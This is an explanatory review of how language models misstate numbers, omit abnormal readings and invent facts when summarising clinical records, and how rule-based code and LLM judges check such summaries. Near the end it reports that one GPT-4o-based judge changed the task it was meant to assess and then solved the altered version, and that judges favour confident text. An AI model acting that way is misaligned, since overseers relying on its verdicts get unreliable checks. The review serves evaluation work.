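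*From Scores to Steps* (2025), a study of medical calculations, sorts mistakes by where they arise. A model may take the wrong value, unit or time point from a note, misinterpret a correct number, or get the arithmetic wrong. Clearer labels in the input may help if a model picks last month's average by mistake, but if it subtracts badly, ordinary code should do the arithmetic.

### "Up sharply to 149/86"

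Rounding twice could produce the 149 from this record. If the 22 systolic readings added up to 3,266, their mean would be 148.45, which rounds to 148. But if a program stored the mean as 148.5, the model would round that to 149. A doctor who notices a small error like this may stop trusting the other numbers.

"Up" is correct, since both averages rose. The systolic average rose from 139 to 148 mmHg, an increase of 9 mmHg, or about 6.5%. Miscopying 148 as 149 exaggerates the increase to 10 mmHg, or 7.2%. The diastolic average rose by only 2 mmHg, or 2.4%. "Sharply" describes both increases, but the record does not define a sharp rise for either measurement.

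"To" is also misleading because it suggests that the blood pressure is at that level now. If the patient averaged 158 in the first week and 138 in the second, with the same number of readings each week, the 14-day average would be 148 even though the blood pressure was falling. Six of the 28 expected readings are missing, and the record does not include the number of readings used for the earlier average.

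That number affects how much the rise means. Suppose that individual systolic readings typically differ from their average by 12 mmHg and vary independently. The difference between two averages would then typically vary by chance by

12 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of readings. With 22 recent and 28 earlier readings, this comes to 3.4 mmHg, so a rise of 9 is probably real. With only three earlier readings it is 7.4, and the same rise could easily be chance.

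### Copying a number is easier than comparing it

*How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on the vital signs of 200 emergency patients, each with 1 to 50 sets of readings. Code generated the questions from templates and computed the correct answers. The models saw the same readings as structured data, as standard sentences, or as note-style text, which used wording from real clinical notes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for structured data first, then for note-style text.

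| Task | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a value | 100 → 99 | 100 → 96 | 95 → 89 |
| Calculate | 97 → 94 | 97 → 93 | 61 → 66 |
| Find the highest, the lowest, or the first past a threshold | 87 → 72 | 95 → 83 | 18 → 26 |
| Count readings that meet a condition | 79 → 62 | 83 → 72 | 16 → 21 |

Summaries rely on the two weaker skills when they mention "the highest reading this week" or "above target on nine days". Extra medical training often made models worse at these skills. On comparison questions with structured data, MedGemma scored 1.6%, while the general model it was built from scored 63.5%. Badly formatted answers may partly explain scores that low, because the scoring required an exact timestamp.

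Nguyen and colleagues also changed the standard sentences one feature at a time. Abbreviating the names of vital signs and removing units caused most of the counting errors, while changing the punctuation had little effect. A developer should therefore give the model "systolic blood pressure 148 mmHg" rather than "SBP 148".

Part of the drop on note-style text may come from errors in the test itself, since a manual check of 100 of these texts found mistakes in four. Current models may also do better than GPT-5, which dates from 2025. Answering a question also differs from writing a summary, where the model makes comparisons without being asked.

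Simple copying looks fairly reliable elsewhere. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), the small model gpt-oss-20b correctly extracted 97.3% of date fields and 92.7% of numeric fields from ultrasound reports on endometriosis. It did worse on fields that needed interpretation.

### Leaving out the abnormal readings

Shukla, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring*, studied a situation closer to the invented patient's. They had models write daily summaries of home monitoring data from people with dementia, including heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and sleep. For each of 100 patient-days, they used code to list the abnormal values and check whether the summary reported them.

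Four open models given the raw readings reported between 0% and 2.1% of the abnormalities. The same models reported 19% to 37% when given averages, minimums, maximums and a marker for abnormal values. They still left out most of the abnormalities, even though code had already identified them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given the data as charts, reported 46%. It was the only model given charts and was not tested on the other formats, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the charts from that of the model.

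The scoring counted a heart rate above 90 as abnormal, although many doctors accept up to 100, and a summary that gave the value got credit only if it also called the value high or abnormal. These strict rules probably lowered every score, but they don't explain why computed statistics helped so much. The omissions were not reflected in ratings of the prose. An LLM judge gave Llama-3-8B's summaries of raw readings 4 out of 5 for clarity, although they reported no abnormalities at all, and gave Gemini's summaries a score of 2.7.

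### Old data and the format of medication lists

A patient's record may contain years of prescriptions, so a model has to separate the patient's current drugs from past ones. Pator (2026), in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, gave five open models the prescriptions of 200 synthetic patients in FHIR format and asked for the active drugs. Each model received the data in four layouts: the original nested code (JSON), a table, plain sentences, and a timeline from oldest to newest.

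The score was F1, which combines precision (P), the share of listed drugs that were correct, with recall (R), the share of active drugs that the model listed:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For Mistral-7B, F1 rose from 0.72 with JSON to 0.91 with sentences. Llama-3.1-8B improved less, from 0.92 to 0.95. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.996 with JSON and 0.985 with sentences, but the difference was not significant.

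The smaller models may have improved because code had already done most of the sorting, rather than because the data was written as prose. The sentence layout put active drugs first, under the heading "Currently active medications". Separating current from past entries before the model sees them would probably help, whatever the layout.

Models missed active drugs more often than they listed wrong ones, and they did worst on long lists. Mistral-7B's recall fell from 0.96 for patients with one active drug to 0.24 for those with 11. The 70B model showed no such drop, even for patients with 16.

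The 70B model's F1 dropped to 0.87 on the timeline, which Pator attributes to difficulty with time order. But most of the wrong entries Pator found there were correct drugs with a catalogue code added to the name, such as "lisinopril 10 MG Oral Tablet (RxNorm: 314076)". The scoring required an exact match, so it counted each of these as both a wrong drug and a missed one. Much of the drop may therefore be due to the scoring method.

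Readers can also mistake current data for old data. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, 2026) reports how hospital clinicians rated summaries of symptoms, vital signs and other data from a cancer-care app made by the researchers' employer. Summaries that clinicians criticised as outdated received some of the lowest ratings, between 2.5 and 3 out of 5. Clinicians thought these summaries were outdated because they did not clearly show what period the data covered. Adding the dates would let clinicians judge how recent the data are and let a checker compare the dates with the record.

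### The wrong side of the body

Thrombectomy removes a clot from a brain artery after a stroke. Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, trained small models on 1,900 free-text German thrombectomy reports and had them summarise the findings of 100 more. Radiologists checked the summaries from the four best models by hand.

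Between 23% and 25% of each model's summaries contained a hallucination. Of all hallucinations, 45% involved the wrong side and 31% the wrong vessel. Summaries that named the side of the reopened vessel were right only 70% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between left and right. The number of attempts to remove the clot was correct in 41% to 76% of the summaries that gave one. Some reports did not state that number, so the models had to infer it.

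Larger, current models may make far fewer of these errors. If the record has a field for the side, code can check it fairly easily because there are few possible values. In free text, the checker has to match each side to the right vessel and ignore "left" when it is a verb, as in "the patient left hospital".

### Checking numbers with ordinary code

A program can check the numbers in a rewrite as follows:

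1. Extract each number with its test, unit, date or period and, where relevant, side of the body.
2. Find the record entry for the same test and date.
3. Convert the units if necessary and compare the values within a stated tolerance.
4. Recalculate every difference, percentage, average and count.
5. Test words such as "rising" against a written rule.

The tolerance should depend on how precisely the rewrite states the number. If w is the written value, r the unrounded value from the record and d the number of decimal places written, the check is:

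|w − r| ≤ 0.5 × 10⁻ᵈ

When 149 is checked against 148, the difference of 1 exceeds the allowed difference of 0.5, so the check fails. A tolerance of 1% would have accepted this difference. The formula also accepts "about 5" for a potassium of 5.3, which moves a high result into the normal range. The program therefore also needs a rule that rounding must not move a value across a reference limit.

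Trend words need rules that clinicians have agreed on beforehand. The rules below are only illustrations.

| Word | Possible rule | Result for the invented patient |
|---|---|---|
| "Up" | The later average is higher | Pass, 148 against 139 |
| "Rising" | The average increased over at least three periods in a row | Flag, because the record has only two periods |
| "Sharply" | The increase exceeds a set limit | Flag until clinicians set a limit |

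Code like this is fast, gives the same answer every time and can show its reasons. Most of its failures come from reading the sentence, not from the arithmetic:

- **Spelled-out numbers.** A search for digits misses "just under one-fifty".
- **Ranges.** "In the 140s" is a fair description of 148, but no entry contains it. The program may also read "3.5 to 5.1" as two potassium results.
- **Derived values.** Mean arterial pressure is the diastolic pressure plus a third of the gap between systolic and diastolic, here 86 + 62/3, or about 107. A program without that formula would flag a correct "107".
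- **A correct number attached to the wrong test.** If the program only asks whether a number appears somewhere in the record, it accepts "potassium was 5.1", because 5.1 is the upper limit of the range.
- **Equivalent units.** For potassium, mEq/L and mmol/L give the same number, so a strict comparison of units raises a false alarm.

Looser matching reduces the false alarms but misses more errors. Matching drug names on a shared catalogue code avoids some of this trade-off, since "metformin 500mg" and "Metformin 500 MG Oral Tablet" can map to the same product.

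### A fact-checker built on rules

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach beyond numbers. Its checker breaks both the summary and the record into claims with four parts: an entity such as a drug or test, an attribute, a value and a time. It pairs each summary claim with the most similar claim from the record, then applies rules.

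The rules flag opposite statements, mismatched numbers or units, events in the wrong order, states that cannot occur together, and missing consequences, such as pneumonia with no antibiotics. Another rule flags important content that the summary omits. A claim that fails any rule counts as unsupported. The checking uses no generative model, although the pairing relies on BioClinicalBERT and Sentence-BERT, smaller language models that turn text into numbers for comparison.

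Zeba and colleagues tested the checker on 3,786 claims from 104 hospital discharge summaries, and report an F1 of 0.856. That figure measures how well it recognises supported claims. The published rates imply these counts:

| | Checker accepts | Checker flags |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims (2,842) | 2,340 | 502 |
| Unsupported claims (944) | 288 | 656 |

The checker missed 288 of the 944 unsupported claims, or 31%, and 43% of its flags were false alarms. A program that accepted every claim would catch no unsupported claims, but it would have a precision of 2,842/3,786 = 0.751 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.858, slightly better than the checker's.

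Other results are hard to reconcile. Recall for supported claims fell from 0.82 to 0.66 when the researchers removed the numerical rule. Under the method they describe, removing a rule can only make the checker accept more claims, so recall should have stayed the same or risen. Two clinicians also judged 97 of the 104 summaries clinically consistent with the records, even though a quarter of the claims in the summaries were supposedly unsupported.

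The test also provides little evidence of how well the checker handles tables of readings, because the checker split its source documents into sentences and mostly compared text with text. Clinicians reviewed the extracted claims before the checker used them, and without that review it would probably make more mistakes.

### Comparing notes with tables

EHR-Inspector compares prose with structured data, but it uses a language model to do so. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool and a test set of 105 hospital notes, with 8,042 items to check against 14 database tables. Clinicians wrote the notes, so the test does not cover model rewrites. A mismatch can also mean the table is wrong or incomplete.

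The system divides a note into segments and turns phrases such as "three days after surgery" into dates. It extracts the items that should appear in the tables and drops past history and future plans. The model then searches the tables with tools that can, for example, retrieve all oxygen readings above 90 during an admission. To check the claim "no fever from day 3 to day 5", it has to examine every temperature in that period, because one normal reading would not confirm it.

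Human annotators found 2,195 of the items inconsistent with the tables, either because the tables had no matching evidence or because a detail conflicted. Among the conflicting details, 50.3% were times and 30.5% were values. If model rewrites follow a similar pattern, a checker that compares only values would miss many errors.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, EHR-Inspector found and correctly classified 73% to 80% of the items, depending on the type of note, under the more lenient of two scoring methods. With the smaller GPT-OSS 20B, the figure was 28% to 30%. These percentages include consistent items, which made up almost three-quarters of the test set, so they do not show what share of the inconsistencies the system caught.

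With every model, the system's most common error was to stop searching before it had found enough evidence. Removing the tools for searching by time and value lowered F1 from 74.8 to 71.3, while removing the tools for matching names to table entries raised it to 76.0.

The rules for dates were also fairly lenient. If a discharge summary gave no clear date for a result, annotators could accept a match from any point in the hospital stay. That is reasonable for judging a doctor's note, but a checker using the same rule would accept a first-day potassium result as the patient's level at discharge.

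## Checking a summary claim by claim against the record

Ordinary code can check a blood pressure value, but it can't easily decide whether a record supports "worsening despite lisinopril". That takes a program that can interpret language. Most such programs work in four steps:

1. Split the rewrite into atomic claims, usually with a language model.
2. For each claim, retrieve the entries in the source record that bear on it.
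3. Judge whether those entries support the claim.
4. Combine the verdicts into a score for the rewrite, and flag the claims that failed.

The table applies these steps to the faulty rewrite from the first section. Its verdict categories come from VeriFact, a system that Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) built to check hospital notes. "Supported" means the record fully backs the claim. "Not Supported" means the record contradicts the claim or backs only part of it, and "Not Addressed" means the record contains nothing about it.

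| Claim | Relevant entries | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has hypertension | Problem list does not mention it | Not Addressed |
| The hypertension is worsening | Average rose, but no diagnosis | Not Supported |
| The patient takes lisinopril | Medication list | Supported |
| Lisinopril is failing to control the blood pressure | No reason given for the prescription | Not Addressed |
| Home readings rose | 139/84, then 148/86 | Supported |
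| The rise was sharp | No definition of a sharp rise | Not Addressed |
| Home readings averaged 149/86 | Mean 148/86 | Not Supported |
| The patient has hyperkalaemia | 5.3, above the range, with "possible haemolysis" | Not Supported |
| Lisinopril caused the hyperkalaemia | No cause recorded | Not Addressed |
| The hyperkalaemia needs urgent attention | No recommendation recorded | Not Addressed |

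Some of these verdicts are debatable. The home readings and the drug partly back the first claim, so another checker could reasonably choose Not Supported.

The last step usually produces two scores, factual precision and factual recall, which work like the precision and recall used earlier for paraphrased notes:

Precision = (1 / |C|) × Σ [d ⊨ c]

Recall = (1 / |S|) × Σ [C ⊨ s]

Here C is the set of claims, d is the source record and S is the set of statements that the rewrite should cover. The brackets equal 1 if the text on the left entails the text on the right, and 0 otherwise. The faulty rewrite has a precision of 2/10, or 0.2. On the seven-item list used earlier for the omission score, its recall is 1/7, or 0.14, because lisinopril is the only item it reports correctly.

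### Finding the evidence

A judge can be wrong just because the search returned the wrong entries. For example, it will probably wrongly accept "hyperkalaemia" if the laboratory's comment is missing, and it will reject the true claim "takes lisinopril" if it doesn't have the medication list.

VeriFact splits both the summary and the patient's notes into facts, and stores those from the notes in a database that can be searched by meaning as well as by wording. For each claim in the summary, it retrieves the most relevant facts, along with the date and type of the note each came from. The number of facts retrieved affected agreement with clinicians more than any other setting. VeriFact agreed with clinicians on whether a claim was supported 62.0% of the time when it retrieved five facts per claim, used the simplest search method and searched only the current hospital stay. Agreement rose to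 89.3% with 50 facts, a better search method and the patient's whole record. It was still rising at 50 facts, the most that the researchers' hardware could handle.

Searching more of the record can turn up old errors that staff have corrected in later notes, and VeriFact treats every note as true.

Retrieval should be easier with structured data. Code can fetch the potassium entry and its comment by test code and date. Claims that connect several tables are harder. CuraView, Ye and colleagues' graded checking system, links each patient's diagnoses, drugs and test results in a graph, so a search for a drug also finds the entries connected to it. The first version of the graph split one patient into three people. Correcting that error, merging duplicate entries and grouping related laboratory tests raised the system's F1 from 0.553 to 0.791, with no change to the judge.

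### What splitting can lose

Splitting a summary into claims needs care, because the checker never receives anything the splitter drops. Each sentence below loses something important when a program splits it carelessly.

| Sentence | Careless split | What disappears | Effect on the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Potassium was high, possibly because of haemolysis" | "Potassium was high"; "The sample was haemolysed" | The hedge | Flags a faithful sentence |
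| "Blood pressure averaged 139/84 in the earlier 14 days" | "Blood pressure averaged 139/84" | The date | Compares the claim with the wrong period |
| "Hyperkalaemia, caused by lisinopril" | "The patient has hyperkalaemia"; "The patient takes lisinopril" | The causal link | Misses the invented cause |

The last row is the most dangerous, because the split turns an invented cause into a true statement about a drug.

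A splitter can also invent claims. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and several conditions they showed no sign of, including an infection around the eye. VeriFact's splitter produced the claim that the heart ultrasound had ruled out the infection, which a heart ultrasound cannot do.

*FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024) compared how four models split 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems into atomic facts. For hospital discharge summaries, o1-mini produced an average of 1.55 facts per sentence, GPT-4o 1.30, Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.98 and the small Llama 3 8B 0.60. A model that averages fewer than one fact per sentence has almost certainly left things out.

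The 2.6-fold gap between o1-mini and Llama is enough to distort an error rate. If one splitter finds 10 claims in a rewrite and another finds 26, a single error gives an error rate of 10% with the first and 4% with the second. Error rates from studies that used different splitters are therefore hard to compare.

Medical experts reviewed the fact lists for 20 notes and judged only one list complete. Every fact they checked from GPT-4o was correct, but 12% were not atomic. Only 45% of the facts from Llama were correct. Some long notes produced lists of more than 200 facts that still had gaps. A current model splitting a short summary should do better, because these models date from 2024 and a note is usually longer and messier than a rewrite.

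A checker can test whether its splitter has lost information by checking whether the claims, taken together, entail the original sentence. Munnangi and colleagues used factual recall to measure this. GPT-4o's facts entailed 79% of the sentences in discharge summaries, while the notes entailed 97% of its facts. The 79% figure is partly a result of the scoring, since a sentence with five facts fails if one is missing. Giving more weight to sentences with more facts, and ignoring fragments such as a lone unit, raised it to 87%.

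Checking whole sentences removes the need to split them into atomic claims, but a partly true sentence then gets a single verdict, and many sentences are hard to check. Chung and colleagues found that 19.8% of sentences in summaries written by doctors were not checkable statements, usually because they were incomplete or vague, compared with only 0.4% of atomic claims from the same summaries.

### How well VeriFact matched clinicians

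Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 100 patients from MIMIC-III, an older release of the MIMIC hospital database. For each patient, they used the doctor's account of the hospital stay and another that Llama 3.1 70B wrote from the notes. They split both accounts into sentences and, separately, into atomic claims, for a total of 13,290 statements. All the evidence was free text, so they did not test how the system would handle tables of readings.

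Twenty-five clinicians checked the statements, with three clinicians per statement. They spent 1,618 hours in total, or almost two and a half minutes per verdict. The researchers used the majority verdict as the ground truth for scoring the system. For 478 statements, the three clinicians gave three different verdicts, so other doctors decided the verdict.

| Text | Agreement between clinicians | System's best agreement with ground truth |
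|---|---|---|
| Model-written, atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Model-written, sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Doctor-written, atomic claims | 73.3% | About 65% |
| Doctor-written, sentences | 66.6% | About 67% |

VeriFact and the clinicians were practically level on atomic claims. The paper's summary suggests that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician, but it compares VeriFact's 92.7% on sentences with the clinicians' 88.5% on atomic claims.

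Even that comparison favours the system, because the clinicians' figure measures how often two individuals agreed, while the system's measures how often it agreed with a majority vote, which removes many individual slips. Suppose the clinicians split two to one on a share b of the claims and were unanimous on the rest. Two clinicians would then agree on 1 − 2b/3 of the claims, and a single clinician would agree with the majority on 1 − b/3. Pairs agreed on 88.5% of claims, so b is about 17%, and a typical clinician sided with the majority about 94% of the time, compared with the system's 88.8%. For sentences, the same calculation gives about 92%, close to the system's 92.7%. Both estimates slightly overstate the clinicians' accuracy, because each clinician's vote helped to decide the majority.

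The system did worse on the doctors' summaries, mainly because it often confused Not Supported with Not Addressed. Treating these two verdicts as one raised its agreement on atomic claims from about 65% to 79%. The doctors had also used information missing from the notes in the database, such as conversations at the bedside.

### Where the clinicians disagreed

At least one clinician chose Not Supported for 3,402 of the statements. Among these, agreement between clinicians fell to 31–34%, depending on the type of text.

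Part of that drop is arithmetic. If one clinician rejects a statement and the other two accept it, only one of the three possible pairs (33%) agrees. An average agreement of about a third therefore suggests that most of these statements split the clinicians two to one. Allowing for the 478 three-way splits, all three clinicians must have agreed on Not Supported for fewer than one in ten of the 3,402 statements.

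The clinicians probably disagreed in part because they were searching long PDF files of notes, where one might find an entry that the others missed. Some disagreement would also have come from the definitions, since deciding whether a claim is "partly supported" takes judgement. The invented patient's record is short enough that everyone would see every entry, so they would disagree only about how to apply the definitions.

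The ground truth for the claims a checker most needs to catch is often a two-to-one vote among clinicians. A checker that agrees with the outvoted clinician is marked wrong, even if that clinician was the only one to find the right note. Developers of these test sets should publish the individual votes so that others can score a checker separately on the claims where clinicians were unanimous.

The choice of ground truth can greatly change a result. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used language models as judges. In one, the judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%.

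### How well VeriFact catches unsupported claims

Overall agreement mostly measures how well a system recognises supported claims, because these make up most of a model-written summary. Two of VeriFact's published scores make it possible to work out a limit for unsupported claims alone. With the two negative verdicts merged, its best setup for atomic claims in model-written text had an agreement of 89.3% and a Gwet's AC1 of 0.88. AC1 corrects agreement for chance:

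AC1 = (p − e) / (1 − e), where e = 2q(1 − q)

Here p is the agreement, and q is the average of the share of claims the system rejected and the share a majority of the clinicians rejected. Solving for q gives about 6%, or at most 8% allowing for rounding.

In 1,000 claims, the system and the clinicians would therefore have made at most about 160 rejections between them. They disagreed on 107 claims, and each disagreement accounts for one rejection. That leaves at most 53 rejections, or about 27 claims that both rejected. The F1 for unsupported claims is therefore at most 2 × 27 / 160, or about 0.34. The system made at least about four mistakes for each unsupported claim it caught, but these figures don't separate missed errors from false alarms.

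The same calculation gives an F1 of about 0.7 for the doctors' summaries. These summaries contained far more statements that the available notes did not support, and many of those statements were probably easy to spot because the notes never mentioned the subject. Errors in the model-written summaries were rarer and may have been subtler.

VeriFact did catch some subtle errors. One summary attributed a patient's breathing tube to worsening septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the notes, the tube was for a procedure and staff removed it shortly afterwards. VeriFact rejected the claim and gave this as the reason.

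Higher figures usually come from planted errors. Ye and colleagues had a model insert mistakes into hospital summaries, such as changing pneumonia to tuberculosis. On 1,103 sentences from 50 patients, the best version of their system, CuraView, caught 90.9% of the contradictions, and 76.5% of its contradiction flags were correct. Planted errors have a known answer, so the test doesn't depend on clinicians agreeing, but many are more clear-cut than the errors models make on their own. CuraView missed a subtler change, which added "severe" before "chest pain". It also wrongly flagged a sentence about intravenous fluids because the discharge instructions implied the treatment but it had no entry of its own. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't reliably check causal claims.

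### Which program should judge the claims?

The judging step can use several kinds of program. The table compares the main ones.

| Verifier | How it works | Cost and privacy | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical entailment model | Labels each claim as entailed, contradicted or neutral | Cheap; can run inside the hospital | Long records, unfamiliar wording, arithmetic |
| Alignment scorer | Scores how well a text backs a claim, from 0 to 1 | Cheap; can run inside the hospital | Misses qualifiers elsewhere in the record; gives no reason |
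| Small trained detector | Gives a verdict and sometimes an explanation | Moderate; needs a graphics processor, but data can stay in the hospital | Little testing on patient data |
| Large LLM judge | Follows a written prompt | Highest cost per claim; data often goes to an outside company | Leniency, sensitivity to the prompt, errors shared with the writer |
| Consistency check | Compares several answers from the writing model | Several times the cost of writing; privacy depends on where that model runs | Accepts errors that the model repeats |

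Entailment models are the oldest of these methods. Ayadi and colleagues used one trained on medical text to score their menstrual health summaries. A common training set, MedNLI, pairs single sentences from hospital notes with short statements that clinicians wrote for the dataset. Training on such pairs does little to prepare a model for a whole record, where the evidence for one claim may be in several places. Munnangi and colleagues found that earlier models of this general type, such as RoBERTa, were consistently worse than GPT-4o at judging entailment.

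Alignment scorers such as AlignScore, published in 2023, are trained on many tasks, including question answering and paraphrase detection. AlignScore splits a long source into chunks, scores a claim against each one, and keeps the highest score. This works well if one passage contains all the evidence. But if the potassium result is in one chunk and the comment about haemolysis is in another, the claim "the patient's potassium is high" could score well on the first chunk alone.

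Small trained detectors are language models trained specifically to check claims against a source. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one called *FaithLens*, which has 8 billion parameters and is small enough to run on one graphics processor. A larger model first wrote explanations for claims with known labels. The researchers threw out examples where the larger model got the label wrong or the explanation didn't help, and trained FaithLens on the rest. They then rewarded it for correct verdicts and for explanations that led a weaker, untrained model to the right verdict.

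Across 12 tests, FaithLens scored higher on average than the much larger GPT-5.2 and o3. None of the tests used patient records, and scores varied a lot between tests. The score for o3 ranged from 67.8 on summaries of CNN news stories to 92.2 on another test. A good average on general text therefore doesn't guarantee good results on a medication list. Li and colleagues describe MedVAL, a method for training models to evaluate medical text. When a MedVAL model with only 4 billion parameters scored clinical summaries, its scores had a correlation of 0.83 with experts' scores, where 1 is the maximum.

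Large LLM judges need no training, so developers can start with a prompt. In the FactEHR study, seven clinical experts labelled 1,036 pairs of texts, and GPT-4o's verdicts had a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.86. It accepted nearly every claim that the experts accepted, but the experts rejected about one in seven of the claims it accepted. Wrongly accepting a claim is the worse error for a safety check, because the claim then reaches the reader without a flag.

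Cost depends on where the model runs. Ye and colleagues put the cost of checking one patient's summary through a commercial service at about 4 US cents, or roughly $14,000 a year at 1,000 patients a day. They ran their own 14-billion-parameter model on a single consumer graphics card, and VeriFact ran on one machine with four professional graphics cards. Both setups could keep patient data in the hospital. To use a commercial service, the hospital needs an agreement that covers health data.

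Consistency checks don't need the record. In SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method for general text, a model answers the same prompt several times, and a program looks for claims in one answer that the others don't support. This relies on the assumption that well-grounded claims tend to recur across answers, while invented ones vary.

Agreement between several generated versions of a patient summary is weak evidence that a claim is correct. A model given a blood pressure of 148/86 and a prescription for lisinopril may write "hypertension" every time, so a consistency check would pass the claim even if the record contains no such diagnosis. If only two of five versions mention a haemolysis comment that is in the record, the check might flag the comment as suspicious. Since the source record is available, it makes more sense to compare each claim with it. Consistency can still help decide which claims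 to check more carefully when a stronger judge model is too expensive to run on all of them.

### Why similarity scores miss these errors

Developers often score summaries without a judge. ROUGE and BLEU, for example, count the words or phrases a summary shares with a reference text. BERTScore compares words by their embeddings, or numerical representations, so it treats "high" and "raised" as similar.

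Scoring a rewrite by the share of its words that appear in the reference can rank a wrong sentence far above a correct one. Suppose the reference is "Home blood pressure averaged 148/86 over 14 days". A rewrite that changes 148/86 to 149/86 shares seven of its eight words with the reference, or 88%. A correct paraphrase, "The mean of the patient's readings at home was 148/86 for the fortnight", shares only two of its 13 words, or 15%.

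Embedding similarity would penalize the paraphrase less, but the wrong number would still barely lower the score. Ye and colleagues point out that changing a dose, a date or a "no" can reverse a sentence's clinical meaning while leaving it very close to the original by this measure. Das, Ahmed and Sakib (2025) give a real example in *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts*. A hospital report said that staff had monitored a patient "off antibiotics" for more than 24 hours. The model Falcon kept most of the important words but wrote that the patient had received antibiotics for 24 hours.

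These scores also need a good reference text. For a table of readings, someone has to write one, and an accurate summary can still differ from it.

A language model is not always the better choice, though. Li and colleagues reviewed one study of clinical summaries in which some LLM judges matched the experts' ratings less closely than BERTScore did. Those ratings covered whole summaries. Overall similarity may be a reasonable guide to the quality of a whole summary, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular claim is true.

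### When the judge shares the writer's mistakes

Developers often use the same model, or one from the same company, to write summaries and to check them. Llama 3.1 70B wrote VeriFact's test summaries, split them into claims and judged the claims. GPT-4o judged the fact lists for FactEHR, and its own lists ranked at or near the top. OpenAI's models served as judges in 90 of the 134 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed.

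Related models are trained on similar text, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If one model adds hypertension to a summary because the record lists lisinopril, a related model checking that summary may accept the claim. Chung and colleagues could detect such errors because clinicians had supplied the correct answers. A hospital that runs a checker every day has no such answers, so a high pass rate could mean that both models make the same mistake.

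Some language model judges also give higher scores to fluent or confident writing, even when it is wrong. One judge based on GPT-4o changed the matching task it was supposed to assess and then solved the changed version. A judge of medical training interviews marked leniently until its prompt included an instruction to be stricter.

The review's most worrying result is that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with experts much less when it checked medical concepts that researchers had altered than when it checked correct ones. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), fell from 0.78 to 0.24. A hospital should therefore test a judge on text with known errors as well as on good summaries.

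A judge may not need to be as capable as the model that wrote the summary. Checking one claim against a few entries is a narrower task than writing a summary, and FaithLens suggests that a small model can do it well after training. Without training, size may matter more. The 14-billion-parameter model behind CuraView caught 43% of the planted contradictions at first and 90.9% after Ye and colleagues trained it on similar errors.

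The training errors and the test errors came from the same generator, so the trained model may have learned patterns specific to that generator. When Ye and colleagues ran the trained model on summaries by a different model, Meditron-7B, it flagged 45 of 154 sentences. It labelled 38 of those as invented facts, the error type it had identified least well in the main test, with an F1 of 0.11. No doctor checked the flags, so many may be false alarms.

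Using several judges can help if they make different mistakes. Suppose that each of three judges misses 20% of unsupported claims. If their misses are independent, a majority vote misses 10.4%:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If all three judges miss the same claims, the vote still misses 20% and costs three times as much, so it makes sense to choose judges from different companies, with at least one unrelated to the model that wrote the summary. Li and colleagues report that judging panels were among the best performers. One panel, which combined GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek, agreed with experts 90% of the time on questions about lung cancer care. The panels and single judges performed different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

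Another safeguard is to require evidence for the judge's verdicts. CuraView requires every contradiction verdict to cite the conflicting entry, and retries up to three times if the model's output is inconsistent. Ordinary code could then confirm that the entry exists and contains the value the judge quoted, which would catch invented evidence. A person would still have to decide whether the entry conflicts with the claim.

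## How often errors occur and how many a checker misses

Published rates of unsupported claims in model-written clinical text range from about 1.5% to more than 40%. Much of that gap arises because studies count different units. Asgari and colleagues found that 1.47% of all the sentences in their notes were unsupported. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, found that 42% of summaries contained at least one invented statement.

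If each sentence has the same chance p of containing an error, and errors are independent, the chance that a document of n sentences contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1.47% of sentences contain an error and a consultation note has 30 sentences, the chance of at least one error in a note is 1 − 0.9853³⁰, or about 36%. The emergency department summaries had a median of 235 words. If that is about 15 sentences, a 42% chance of an error per summary corresponds to 3.6% per sentence, about two and a half times the rate in the consultation notes. Comparing 42% per summary directly with 1.47% per sentence would make the difference look like almost 30 times.

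Errors are probably not independent. A long or confusing record gives the model more chances to go wrong, and one misreading can affect several sentences. Prompts also matter. Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments with 25 notes each, and a single experiment produced 54 of the 191 unsupported sentences. Those 54 fell in at most 25 notes, so even if the other 137 were each in a different note, at most 162 of the 450 notes (36%) contained an unsupported sentence. Further clustering would lower that share and raise the number of errors in each affected note.

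The error rate also depends on how errors are defined, and Vachhani and colleagues found different rates with strict and looser judges. It depends on the source material too, because a model summarising a finished clinical note has less to interpret than one working from a conversation.

### Four measurements

Two newer studies used other units. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) counted physicians' comments. *Faithful by Design* (2026), a benchmark by a different Williams, used a three-point scale.

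| Text | Models | What reviewers counted | Unsupported | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation notes | GPT-4 | Sentences | 1.47% of 12,999 in the notes | 3.45% of 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Emergency summaries | GPT-4 | Summaries with an error, out of 100 | 42% invented, 10% inaccurate | 47% |
| Emergency summaries | GPT-3.5-turbo | Summaries with an error, out of 100 | 64% invented, 36% inaccurate | 50% |
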